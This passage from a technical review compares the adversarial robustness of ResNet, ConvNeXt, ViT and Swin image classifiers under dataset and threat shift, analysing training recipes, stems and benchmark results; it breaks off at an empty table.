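Other recent studies address only part of the question. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) covers both attacks and unfamiliar images but does not combine them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) treats the shifted images as the attack. In that test, four large CLIP models, which learn from captioned images from the web, failed on only 6% to 10% of the ImageNet-R renditions. A model with Swin-L's clean accuracy would get more than half of them wrong, according to the line Li and colleagues fitted for clean accuracy. The two tests may score the images slightly differently, but that cannot explain so large a gap.

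It is also unclear what counts as a shift for a model trained on web-scale data. Li, Klein and colleagues point out in *LAION-C* that web-scale training sets already contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so most of the standard ImageNet corruptions are no longer new to models trained on them. The same may be true of drawings and other renditions. If a robust model trained on a billion web images landed far above the line, part of the reason could be that it had seen such pictures in training. Its users would still benefit, but the result would be weak evidence that its robustness holds up on pictures that are new to it.

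## ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin trained by one group

Architectures are hard to compare on a leaderboard because the models are trained differently. The first comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks had the same problem, and researchers drew opposite conclusions from them in 2021 and 2022.

### The dispute over transformers

Several groups reported in 2021 that transformers withstand attacks better than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that the comparisons were unfair. Those studies typically compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights to a ViT-B with about 86 million, and the two networks differed in training data, training length and augmentation. Bai's group instead compared the ResNet-50 to DeiT-S, a small ViT with 22 million weights and a training recipe that needs no data beyond ImageNet.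 After 100 epochs (passes through the training set) of ordinary training, both networks had a clean accuracy of about 77%.

The transformer DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet-50 only at a very small radius. Under AutoAttack at an l-infinity radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 22.1% and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. At 4/255, the radius that defences usually aim for and about sixteen times larger, both scored 0%.

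Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially, using a single attack step to save time. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the ResNet-50 reached 26.4% accuracy and DeiT-S reached 35.5%. But the ResNet-50 used the ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner at zero, while DeiT-S used the smooth GELU. With GELU, the ResNet-50 also reached 35.5%.

The group could not make the two recipes fully equal. Adversarial training of the ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, and was unstable with strong augmentation. DeiT-S also had trouble with strong augmentation, reaching only about 4% accuracy against a five-step attack. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. With the ResNet's optimiser and light augmentation, DeiT-S trained without trouble but scored only 31.9% under 100 steps of PGD, about the same as the ReLU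 ResNet-50 at 32.3%.

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) also tried to equalize training in *RobustART*, training 49 architectures for 100 epochs with the same light augmentation and no adversarial training. Transformers did better under attack, while convolutional networks did better on corrupted and unusual images that had not been attacked. Bai's group, by contrast, had found no real difference under attack and an advantage for transformers on unusual images.

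The choice of radius explains part of this. In Tang's experiments, DeiT beat ResNeXt, a close relative of ResNet, under PGD at a radius of 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255. The shared augmentation probably explains much of the rest, because it was too light for a transformer. A ViT-B trained with it reached only 66.7% clean accuracy, against 76.3% for a ResNet-50. When Tang and colleagues used a recipe designed for ViTs, the ViT-B's clean accuracy rose to 75.1%, and its score on ImageNet-C, the standard set of corrupted images, rose from 30.0 to 41.5, level with the ResNet-50's 41.4. Identical settings can therefore make a comparison unfair by favouring the architecture they were designed for.

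*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) added three features of transformers to convolutional networks: a first layer that cuts the image into separate patches, larger convolution windows, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. Larger patches raised scores on robustness tests but sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images. However, the paper aimed to close the gap between convolutional networks and transformers that Bai's group had found on out-of-distribution images, which involve no attacker.

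### ARES-Bench and its robustness curves

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) published the first large comparison of adversarially trained versions of all four architectures, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 ImageNet models. They adversarially trained twelve of these models themselves, including the Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L that lead OODRobustBench, using three PGD steps at a radius of 4/255.

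Liu and colleagues measure a robustness curve for each model because accuracy at a single perturbation radius can mislead. They search for the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds on each image, then plot the share of images the model still classifies correctly at each radius. The curves of normally trained networks fall at different rates. Swin-B has high clean accuracy but loses it quickly as the radius grows, while ViT is the most resistant to larger perturbations.

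The adversarially trained architectures rank in much the same order at every test radius, provided they were trained at the same radius. A ResNet-152 that another group trained at a larger radius (16/255 according to the main text, 8/255 according to the appendix) scores 41.0% at 4/255, below the 46.7% of Liu's ResNet-152, but it scores higher than Liu's at 8/255.

The next table gives the clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, of the main adversarially trained models. All were trained against only the l-infinity attack.

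| Model | Clean | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.0 | 34.1 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 42.2 | 61.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 72.4 | 46.7 | 62.0 |
| ViT-S | 70.7 | 43.7 | 63.6 |
| ViT-B | 74.7 | 49.7 | 69.5 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 77.3 | 54.3 | 71.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.2 | 56.8 | 71.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 | 73.7 |
| Swin-S | 76.6 | 55.6 | 71.6 |
| Swin-B | 76.6 | 57.3 | 72.6 |
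| Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 | 74.7 |

These scores come from a sample of 1,000 images, so a difference of a point or so means little. They differ slightly from the OODRobustBench scores for the same models, which come from 5,000 images.

Attention does not seem to be necessary for robustness, since ConvNeXt has none and comes within about two points of Swin at every size. Size doesn't explain ResNet's lower scores either, because ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S are smaller than ResNet-152 and still score 8 to 9 points higher. Liu and colleagues credit the three design features from the 2022 paper, but did not test this by adding or removing them. Their explanation also does not fit ViT-B well, since it has a patch layer too but scores 7 points below ConvNeXt-B. Singh and colleagues also found that replacing the patch layer with a convolutional stem makes ViTs more robust.

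ViT does relatively better under the l2 attack than under the l-infinity attack. The gap between ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B shrinks from 7 points under l-infinity to 1.9 under l2, less than the difference in their clean accuracy. ViT-S is 3 points behind ResNet-152 under l-infinity but 1.6 points ahead under l2. An l2 radius of 0.5 is a mild test for large photographs, so these results mainly suggest that ViT's weakness is specific to the attack it trained on.

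### MixUp contributed most of the gain from training techniques

Liu's group also tested how much of the robustness came from the techniques they had added to adversarial training. They started with a plain Swin-S and added one technique at a time. RandAugment applies random changes to training images, such as shearing or altered contrast. MixUp blends two training images and their labels. Label smoothing lowers the target for the true class slightly below 100%, and weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training.

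| Training of Swin-S | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No added techniques | 73.9 | 48.7 |
| With RandAugment | 74.5 | 49.7 |
| With MixUp as well | 76.4 | 54.9 |
| With label smoothing as well | 76.9 | 55.4 |
| With weight averaging as well | 76.6 | 55.6 |

MixUp accounts for 5.2 of the 6.9 points. The other steps each add a point or less, which is too small a gain to confirm with one training run per setting and 1,000 test images. The order of the steps may also affect these gains, because the group never tested MixUp without RandAugment. Weight decay, which pushes the weights towards zero, lowered robust accuracy from 55.4% to between 53.7% and 54.7%, depending on its strength. Liu and colleagues explain these results by overfitting, which is common in adversarial training. In their view, the augmentation already prevents most overfitting, so strong weight decay only limits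 what the network can learn.

They also tried starting from pretrained weights. A Swin-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, reached 57.4%, against 57.3% for one trained from scratch. The benefit was speed, since after 100 epochs it was already about as robust as the model trained from scratch. Weights from SimMIM, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, gave 55.9%. A ViT-B that started from CLIP's image encoder reached only 42.8%, 6.9 points below the version trained from scratch. A model that performs well on clean images is therefore not always a good starting point for adversarial training.

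### Adversarial training and accuracy on unfamiliar pictures

Robustness falls under dataset shift partly because accuracy falls even without an attack, and adversarial training itself affects that accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured this effect on seven shifted collections. Four also appear in OODRobustBench, and the other three are ImageNet-V (objects from unusual viewpoints), Stylized-ImageNet (photographs repainted to remove their original textures) and ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches). Each pair in the table gives accuracy after normal training, then after adversarial training. For ImageNet-C, the numbers are instead a score based on errors relative to an old network, AlexNet, and higher is better.

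| Test set | ResNet-152 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 20.0 → 13.0 | 26.3 → 16.5 | 13.2 → 12.7 | 25.5 → 15.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 6.4 → 5.4 | 36.6 → 12.2 | 11.4 → 8.9 | 35.8 → 13.1 |
| ImageNet-V | 14.8 → 9.4 | 19.9 → 11.5 | 13.3 → 9.4 | 20.2 → 11.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 30.7 → 24.4 | 53.2 → 38.8 | 34.3 → 36.6 | 45.6 → 39.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 40.5 → 47.2 | 51.3 → 56.8 | 32.8 → 50.7 | 46.6 → 53.5 |
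| Stylized-ImageNet | 10.3 → 16.7 | 21.5 → 23.6 | 10.9 → 22.2 | 17.9 → 22.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.9 → 29.9 | 38.2 → 43.6 | 23.7 → 35.7 | 32.4 → 39.3 |

For three of the four architectures, accuracy falls on four test sets and rises on the other three. It rises only on pictures with an unusual style, and falls on corrupted photographs, difficult photographs, and photographs of objects in odd positions or settings. Liu's group summarises this as a loss on most shifted datasets, which is correct but omits the difference between types of image. Their conclusion also lists style transfer among the weak points of adversarially trained models, although their own scores for restyled pictures went up.

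A separate experiment helps to explain the gains. The group removed fine detail from each image and measured how much detail a model needed to classify it correctly. Adversarial training lowered the average from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet-50 and from 28.1 to 21.6 for Swin-B. A network that relies less on fine texture should cope better with drawings, which have little of it, but this does not help with unfamiliar viewpoints.

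Unlike the other architectures, ViT-B has a higher average over all the test sets after adversarial training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacked images act as augmentation for an architecture with few built-in assumptions about images. But this gain is measured against a weak baseline, a normally trained ViT-B with a clean accuracy of only 75.8%. A ViT-B that first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images (a method called MAE) reached 83.6%. It scored 24.9% on ObjectNet and 37.7% on ImageNet-A, far above the adversarially trained version. Compared with the MAE model, the adversarially trained ViT-B loses accuracy under shift much as the other architectures do.

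### The four architectures under dataset shift and threat shift

Li and colleagues tested four of Liu's models on OODRobustBench and presented the results as a comparison of architectures. ResNet-152 has about 60 million weights, and the other three have 87 to 89 million. The "effective" columns show adversarial effective robustness, which is the distance from the fitted line.

| Model | Robust, ID | Robust, dataset shift | Effective, dataset shift | Robust, threat shift | Effective, threat shift |
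|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 43.6 | 14.1 | −1.26 | 17.2 | −3.47 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.0 | 21.7 | +0.33 | 27.0 | −0.63 |
| ViT-B | 45.9 | 18.0 | +1.51 | 23.0 | +0.98 |
| Swin-B | 56.3 | 21.5 | −0.07 | 27.0 | −0.72 |

The fitted line makes it possible to split each gain over ResNet-152 into two parts. One is the gain that the line predicts from higher ID robustness, and the other is the change in effective robustness. For ConvNeXt-B under dataset shift, with the line's slope of 0.486:

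$$\underbrace{21.74-14.13}_{7.6}\;\approx\;\underbrace{0.486\times(56.02-43.62)}_{6.0}\;+\;\underbrace{0.33-(-1.26)}_{1.6}$$

The line for threat shift, reconstructed from the same published results, has a slope of about 0.556. The gains over ResNet-152 then divide as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Shift | Total gain | From higher ID robustness | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | dataset | 7.6 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
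| Swin-B | dataset | 7.3 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| ViT-B | dataset | 3.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | threat | 9.7 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Swin-B | threat | 9.8 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| ViT-B | threat | 5.7 | 1.3 | 4.4 |

The ID robustness of ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B predicts about four fifths of their gain under dataset shift. ViT-B, by contrast, is only 2.3 points more robust than ResNet-152 on ID images but 3.9 points more robust on shifted ones. Even so, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B are 3 to 4 points more robust than ViT-B under either kind of shift.

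The effective gains also depend on the baseline, ResNet-152, which is further below the line than the smaller ResNets. If the baseline were ResNet-50, whose effective robustness is −0.53 under dataset shift, ConvNeXt-B's effective gain would be 0.9 points instead of 1.6.

ViT-B's 3.9-point lead over ResNet-152 in robust accuracy under dataset shift comes partly from its higher accuracy without an attack. ViT-B classifies 39.9% of the unattacked shifted images correctly and ResNet-152 classifies 34.4%, although their clean accuracies on ordinary images differ by only 2 points. Of the shifted images each model classifies correctly, ViT-B still gets 45% right under attack, compared with 41% for ResNet-152. At ResNet-152's rate, ViT-B's robust accuracy would be 16.4%, so its higher accuracy without an attack accounts for about 2.2 of the 3.9 points. Much of that higher accuracy probably comes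 from the corrupted images. In ARES-Bench, the adversarially trained ViT-B scores 36.6 on ImageNet-C and ResNet-152 scores 24.4, while the two are almost equal on ObjectNet.

### ResNet-152 had a different training recipe

The four models were trained differently, so these comparisons do not measure the effect of architecture alone. Liu and colleagues report in their appendix that they trained the ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin models for 300 epochs with AdamW and a learning rate that fell smoothly. They trained all the ResNets, including ResNet-152, for 95 epochs with the older optimiser SGD and a learning rate that fell in steps. ResNet-152 therefore had less than a third as many passes through the data as the other three models.

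It is less clear whether the augmentation also differed. The appendix lists the remaining settings as the same for all the models, which would include RandAugment and MixUp. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which used four of Liu's models, describes the three newer architectures as having stronger augmentation than the ResNet. Liu's group also writes that it ran the ablation on Swin and ViT because some of the techniques do not suit older networks such as ResNets.

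The comparison between Swin-S and ResNet-152 depends heavily on whether ResNet-152 was trained with strong augmentation. With the full recipe, Swin-S scored 55.6% under AutoAttack, 8.9 points above ResNet-152. Without the added techniques, it scored 48.7%, only 2 points above. If ResNet-152 was trained without strong augmentation, the plain Swin-S is the fairer comparison, and most of the newer architecture's apparent advantage disappears. If ResNet-152 did have the augmentation, the gap is 8.9 points, but the longer schedule and different optimiser could still account for some of it.

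The results from Bai and colleagues also suggest that training matters a great deal. Their GELU ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, both trained for 100 epochs, tied at 35.5%. In ARES-Bench, the similarly sized ViT-S leads the ResNet-50 by 9.6 points. The ResNets score about the same in the two studies (35.5% and 34.1%), so the gap comes mainly from the small ViT's higher score in ARES-Bench, 43.7% compared with 35.5%. The longer training schedule plausibly explains much of that improvement, although the training attack and test images also differed. The ARES-Bench ResNet-50 reached 34.1% with no reported change of activation function, whereas Bai's ReLU ResNet-50 reached only 26.4% with a one-step training attack. GELU may therefore help less when the training attack is stronger.

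Comparisons among ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B are safer because these three shared a training recipe. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B are practically tied on every measure. They are about 10 points more robust than ViT-B on ordinary images but have lower effective robustness. The obvious design difference is that ViT uses a single coarse grid. However, Liu's group based the recipe on Swin's and tuned most of it on Swin-S, so ViT may have been at a disadvantage.

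### The same architectures from other groups

Effective robustness does not depend on architecture alone, since models of the same architecture from different groups lie at different distances from the line. A Swin-B in EasyRobust, a toolkit by Mao and colleagues, has 46.5% robust accuracy on ordinary images and 15.4% under dataset shift, which puts it about 1.5 points below the line. Liu's Swin-B is almost exactly on the line. This difference is nearly as large as the 1.6 points of effective robustness that separate ConvNeXt-B from ResNet-152.

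Other transformers vary even more. XCiT-L12, a transformer from Debenedetti and colleagues in which attention connects feature channels instead of image positions, is about 1.6 points below the line, probably in part because their recipe works poorly on noisy images. Under threat shift, XCiT-L12 and EasyRobust's Swin-B are within about 0.2 points of the line, so their shortfall is specific to changed images.

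The plain ViT-B from Singh and colleagues is at the other extreme, about 2.7 points above the dataset-shift line and 2.9 points above the threat-shift line. Liu's ViT-B has lower effective robustness on both shifts, at +1.5 and +1.0 points. Two groups have therefore trained a ViT-B that does better under shift than its ordinary robustness predicts. This is the best evidence that the architecture itself contributes, although it rests on two models.

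The 2.7-point difference between the two ViT-Bs may come from their starting points. Liu's was trained from scratch, while Singh's started from strong weights pretrained on clean images. If that pretraining used a larger collection than the standard ImageNet, some of the difference would come from the extra data. In ARES-Bench, normal training on ImageNet-21K raised a ViT-B's accuracy from 13.2% to 27.4% on ObjectNet and from 11.4% to 44.5% on ImageNet-A. Singh's ViT-B has almost the same accuracy as Liu's on ordinary images (73.0% and 72.8%) but is 2.5 points more accurate on shifted images without an attack. Extra data would explain this pattern, but different augmentation could also produce it.

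Across these groups, transformers range from 1.6 points below the line to 2.7 points above it. This spread of more than 4 points is larger than the difference between ResNet-152 and ViT-B in Liu's set. A transformer architecture alone is therefore not a good reason to expect a model to hold up well under shift.

### Robust models and human categories

Researchers have sometimes taken robust networks' reliance on shapes as a sign that the networks classify pictures more like people do. In the November 2026 study, Reznik and colleagues tested this with Liu's ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. They used a search algorithm to adjust the inputs of an image generator, BigGAN, until two of the models disagreed about the picture, with one giving a high probability to one class, such as lion, and the other to a different class, such as race car. They made three pictures for each combination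 of six model pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, for a total of 1,008.

Sixty people then judged 168 pictures each, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence. Every picture received ten judgements. People mostly agreed with one another, and the majority choice of the other nine people who judged the same picture predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models used to create a picture predicted the answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the models predicted the answers only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

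None of the four models stood out in how often it matched people's answers. The average was about 50% partly because each answer agrees with exactly one of the two models compared, so one model can score above half only if another scores below it. A high score was possible for a single model, since in simulations where people's answers followed one model's preferences, that model matched about 86% of them. On a measure that also took confidence into account, agreement was weak for ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L and did not differ reliably from chance for ViT-B and Swin-L.

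Pictures created with other models are a fairer test of how much robust models and people disagree in general. On these pictures, the four models matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust ImageNet models averaged 67.3%, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on average. Among the 17, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports no significant correlation between agreement with people and either clean or robust accuracy, though 17 models may be too few to detect a moderate one. ResNet-101, the least robust of the four (42.2% accuracy under AutoAttack), agreed with people significantly more often than Swin-L, the most robust (62.3%).

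The study cannot show which architecture is closest to human vision, because the training recipes differed and there was only one trained copy of each model. Its test images also differ from both kinds of shift in OODRobustBench, since they are artificial and no attacker perturbs them within a fixed radius. The study does show a limit on how far robustness carries over. Adversarial training requires stable answers only within a small distance of the training photographs. Swin-L had 20 points more robust accuracy than ResNet-101, but on images farther from those photographs, its answers were no closer to those of people.

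## ConvNeXt and ViT with a changed first layer and a changed training recipe

When two groups train the same architecture with different recipes, comparing their results doesn't show which part of the recipe made the difference. Singh and colleagues therefore changed one thing at a time in three small architectures, starting with the first layer and then moving to three parts of the training. The training changes produced most of the gain against the l-infinity attack. The new first layer helped ConvNeXt little against that attack, but it often helped a lot against l2 and l1 attacks, which weren't used in training.

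### Earlier recipes with light augmentation

Transformers normally need heavy augmentation. Besides RandAugment and MixUp, the usual set includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the labels, and Random Erasing, which blanks out a rectangle. Bai and colleagues found that adversarial training with this set made the small transformer DeiT-S collapse, and they prevented this by phasing the set in over ten epochs. They thought that the attack and augmentation together had made the images too hard to learn.

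Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, concluded that it was better to drop heavy augmentation. They tried all sixteen combinations of the four augmentations on a very small XCiT, using 100 ImageNet classes. The best robust accuracy, 39.2%, came from using none of them or only Random Erasing, while using all four gave 35.4%. They then changed the training recipe of a larger XCiT step by step on the full ImageNet, starting from random weights each time.

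| Training of XCiT-S12 | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.7 | 28.7 |
| With the attack radius growing over the first 10 epochs | 72.0 | 29.4 |
| With only cropping, flipping and colour changes as augmentation | 71.7 | 38.8 |
| With weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 72.3 | 41.8 |

Lighter augmentation accounts for 9.4 of the 13.1 points. The same recipe raised DeiT-S from 32.7% to 37.9%. ConvNeXt-T, the smallest standard ConvNeXt, failed to train with heavy augmentation, ending at 0.08% accuracy even on clean images, but reached 44.4% under AutoAttack with the light recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial training already takes up much of a network's capacity, and that heavy augmentation takes up more without improving generalisation.

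Heavy augmentation can't fully explain the collapse, because Liu's group used it to train ConvNeXt and Swin models from scratch for 300 epochs, and MixUp was their most useful addition. The problem seems more likely to lie in the first few epochs. Debenedetti and colleagues successfully trained a DeiT-S with heavy augmentation, reaching 32.7%, where Bai's run had failed. They suspected their slower start made the difference, since they raised the learning rate over ten epochs instead of five. Singh and colleagues similarly note that long schedules leave room for a gentler start.

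### The patch stem and the convolutional stem

ConvNeXt's standard first layer, the patch stem, is a single convolution followed by a normalisation layer. The convolution's 4×4 window moves four pixels at a time, so the windows don't overlap, and a 224×224 image becomes a 56×56 map.

The convolutional stem that Singh and colleagues designed for ConvNeXt-T produces a map of the same size in two steps. A 3×3 convolution that moves two pixels at a time gives a 112×112 map, then a second one gives the 56×56 map. A normalisation layer and the GELU activation follow each convolution. Each position in the 56×56 map depends on a 7×7 area of the image, and neighbouring areas overlap by three pixels. The rest of the network stays the same. The change increases the number of weights by 0.1% and the computation by 2.9%.

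ViT has to shrink the image further, from 224×224 pixels to a 14×14 grid of tokens. Its patch stem does this in one step by dividing the image into separate 16×16 squares. For the convolutional version, Singh and colleagues adopted a stem that Xiao and colleagues had proposed for ordinary training. Four 3×3 convolutions each halve the width and height, so the map shrinks to 112×112, 56×56, 28×28 and finally 14×14. In ViT-S the number of feature channels doubles at each step, from 48 to 384. Each token then depends on a 31×31 area of pixels, which overlaps the neighbouring token's area by almost half its width. This stem increases the number of weights by 3.3% and the computation by 8.1%.

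The third architecture, isotropic ConvNeXt, cuts the image into 16×16-pixel squares and keeps a 14×14 grid throughout, like ViT, but uses ConvNeXt's convolutions in place of attention. It gets the same convolutional stem as ViT.

### From 37.6% to 49.5% robust accuracy

The baseline is 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights, with a two-step l-infinity attack at 4/255 and only random cropping as augmentation. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it. The numbers are robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack on 5,000 images, and "CS" stands for convolutional stem.

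| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, CS | Isotropic | Isotropic, CS | ViT-S | ViT-S, CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.1 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 33.5 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Warm start | 41.6 | 42.2 | 38.9 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 47.5 | 38.5 | 42.1 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| 300 epochs | 48.6 | 49.5 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

For the warm start, Singh and colleagues began adversarial training from a network already trained on clean ImageNet images. Such a network has practically no robustness at 4/255, but its low loss on clean images makes the first stage of adversarial training much easier. No trained weights existed for the versions with a convolutional stem, so they attached an untrained stem to a trained network and trained the combined network on clean images for another 100 epochs. The warm start added 4.6 points to ConvNeXt-T and 9.9 points to ViT-S, both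 with the convolutional stem.

Also pretraining the warm-start weights on the larger ImageNet-21K did not help. After 50 epochs, robust accuracy changed by +0.2 points for ConvNeXt-T and −0.4 points for ViT-B, both within the sampling error.

The warm start also made heavy augmentation usable from the first epoch. When the group used heavy augmentation on a randomly initialized ConvNeXt, training failed, as it had for Debenedetti and colleagues. After a warm start, heavy augmentation improved ConvNeXt-T with the stem by 5.3 points. ViT-S with the stem lost 0.3 points, and gained 4.1 only when training lasted 300 epochs.

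Singh and colleagues explain this difference by arguing that heavy augmentation makes the learning problem harder and that networks with a single coarse grid need more time to solve it. Clean accuracy fits this account. ViT-S with the stem fell from 71.2% to 69.9% when heavy augmentation was added and rose to 72.5% with longer training, as one would expect if the network had not finished learning. The isotropic ConvNeXt behaved much like the ViT, although it has no attention, so the single grid is a more likely cause than attention. But the group did not train any network for 300 epochs with light augmentation, so some of the ViT's 4.1 points may come from the longer training alone.

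Strong weight decay also hurts under the new recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues got their best results with a weight decay of 0.5, and guessed that it was making up for the augmentation they had removed. With heavy augmentation, the same value lowered ConvNeXt-T with the stem from 47.5% to 27.5% and ViT-S with the stem from 44.0% to 37.2%. Each recipe is best used whole, because a setting that helps in one can do serious harm in the other.

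### How much of this is a matter of training time

Singh and colleagues compare training compute by counting the forward and backward passes through the network per image. The ConvNeXt-T from Debenedetti and colleagues took 220 passes and reached 44.4%. Singh's two versions each took 150 passes and reached 46.5% with the ordinary patch stem and 47.5% with the convolutional stem.

This count excludes the normal training used for the warm start. For the version with the convolutional stem, the extra 100 epochs of normal training alone bring the total to 250. The warm start saves training when suitable weights can be downloaded, but it is doubtful that it does when they have to be trained first.

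The warm start seems to matter less with enough adversarial training. Liu's ConvNeXt-B, trained from scratch for 300 epochs with a three-step attack, scores 55.8% in Singh's evaluation. The best ConvNeXt-B from Singh and colleagues, trained with a warm start, the new stem, 250 epochs and the same number of attack steps, scores 56.3%. Their plain ConvNeXt-B reached 54.3% after 50 epochs with a two-step attack, an eighth of the passes through the network used for Liu's model. A warm start probably helps mainly by speeding up training, as Liu's group also found for Swin-B.

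More attack steps in training bring small gains. Going from one step to two raised the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-T with the stem from 46.4% to 47.5% in 50-epoch runs. Going from two to three added 0.7 points for ConvNeXt-T in 300-epoch runs, and 0.1 for ConvNeXt-B. But training with a single step is riskier than these small differences suggest. The largest XCiT from Debenedetti and colleagues reached only 43.8% with one step, below the medium-sized one, and 47.6% with two.

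A warm start also works for larger radii. Singh and colleagues trained their 50-epoch ConvNeXt-B with the stem, already robust at 4/255, for 25 more epochs at 8/255. It reached 33.2% robust accuracy at that radius, compared with 28.7% for a large XCiT that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained at 8/255 from the start.

### Robustness to l2 and l1 attacks

All of these networks were trained against l-infinity attacks only. Singh and colleagues then tested them with an l2 attack of radius 2 and an l1 attack of radius 75. The table gives robust accuracy with the patch stem, then with the convolutional stem.

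| Training | ConvNeXt-T, l2 | ConvNeXt-T, l1 | ViT-S, l2 | ViT-S, l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.9 → 40.2 | 8.8 → 18.6 | 35.5 → 39.2 | 15.1 → 20.4 |
| Warm start | 42.4 → 42.4 | 18.9 → 19.7 | 34.5 → 47.1 | 12.6 → 23.2 |
| Heavy augmentation | 38.1 → 47.8 | 14.9 → 24.6 | 37.3 → 47.1 | 16.2 → 25.9 |
| 300 epochs | 38.0 → 48.4 | 14.9 → 24.5 | 37.5 → 50.4 | 15.1 → 26.7 |

In the baseline, the stem adds 11.3 points to ConvNeXt-T under the l2 attack but only 0.5 under l-infinity, the attack used in training. Testing with l-infinity alone would have missed nearly all of this benefit.

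The second row shows that after a warm start with light augmentation, ConvNeXt-T does equally well under l2 with either stem. Heavy augmentation then lowers the patch version's l2 robustness by 4.3 points and raises the convolutional version's by 5.4. The ConvNeXt-T that Debenedetti and colleagues trained with light augmentation also has an ordinary patch stem, and it scores 45.3% under l2, well above the 38.0% of Singh's fully trained patch version. So a patch stem does not necessarily give a ConvNeXt poor robustness under l2. The convolutional stem seems to let ConvNeXt-T benefit from heavy augmentation without losing robustness to other attacks.

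The benefit is also much smaller in bigger networks. Singh and colleagues trained four of them with each stem for 50 epochs, using a warm start and heavy augmentation.

| Model | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 52.3 → 52.4 | 43.8 → 50.9 | 19.5 → 25.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.3 → 54.4 | 48.5 → 50.1 | 23.7 → 24.8 |
| ViT-M | 47.2 → 48.8 | 49.0 → 50.6 | 29.2 → 28.1 |
| ViT-B | 50.0 → 52.6 | 52.1 → 54.4 | 33.1 → 31.2 |

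ConvNeXt-S, with 50 million weights, still gains 7 points under l2. ConvNeXt-B gains 1.5 points, and only with a third convolution in its stem. Both ViTs gain about 2 points under l2 and lose 1 to 2 points under l1. In their introduction, Singh and colleagues report "quite a large boost" against unseen l1 and l2 attacks, which fairly describes the results for the small networks but not for ConvNeXt-B or the two ViTs.

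In the larger networks, the choice between ViT and ConvNeXt matters more for unseen attacks than the choice of stem. With the convolutional stem and 250 epochs, ViT-B has 54.7% robust accuracy under l-infinity and ConvNeXt-B has 56.1%. Under the unseen attacks, ViT-B leads by 56.3% to 49.1% for l2 and by 32.1% to 23.3% for l1. Singh and colleagues also retested the ResNet-50 and DeiT-S that had tied under l-infinity in Bai's study. On Singh's test images, the two were still close under l-infinity, at 35.5% and 36.6%, but under l2 ResNet-50 scored 18.2% and DeiT-S 41.4%. Bai's conclusion that the two architectures are equally robust therefore holds for l-infinity, the attack used in training, but not for l2.

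### Why the stem might help

An earlier component study seems at first to point the other way, because in it a patch stem improved robustness. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, changed a ResNet-50 step by step into a ConvNeXt and adversarially trained each version for 16 epochs. Replacing the ResNet's first layers with a patch stem raised robust accuracy under l2 from 16.7% to 35.4%, but barely changed it under l-infinity. Adding GELU as well raised l-infinity robust accuracy from 27.4% to 33.4%.

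The two results are compatible, because the new convolutional stem, a sequence of small convolutions, is quite unlike a ResNet's 7×7 convolution and pooling. The patch stem did better than the ResNet's layers, and the convolutional stem usually does better than the patch stem.

Croce and Hein conjectured that the patch stem works by reducing the number of dimensions, since it handles each small block of pixels separately. For a change δ to d pixel values,

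$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

so with a smaller d the two norms are closer together, and training against one should help more against the other. The later results count against separate blocks as the key ingredient, because the convolutional stem has overlapping windows and mostly transfers better.

Singh and colleagues tried several stems on ConvNeXt-T. They used a warm start for the rest of the network and trained for 50 epochs with heavy augmentation. "Step" is how many pixels or map positions the window moves at a time.

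| Stem of ConvNeXt-T | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
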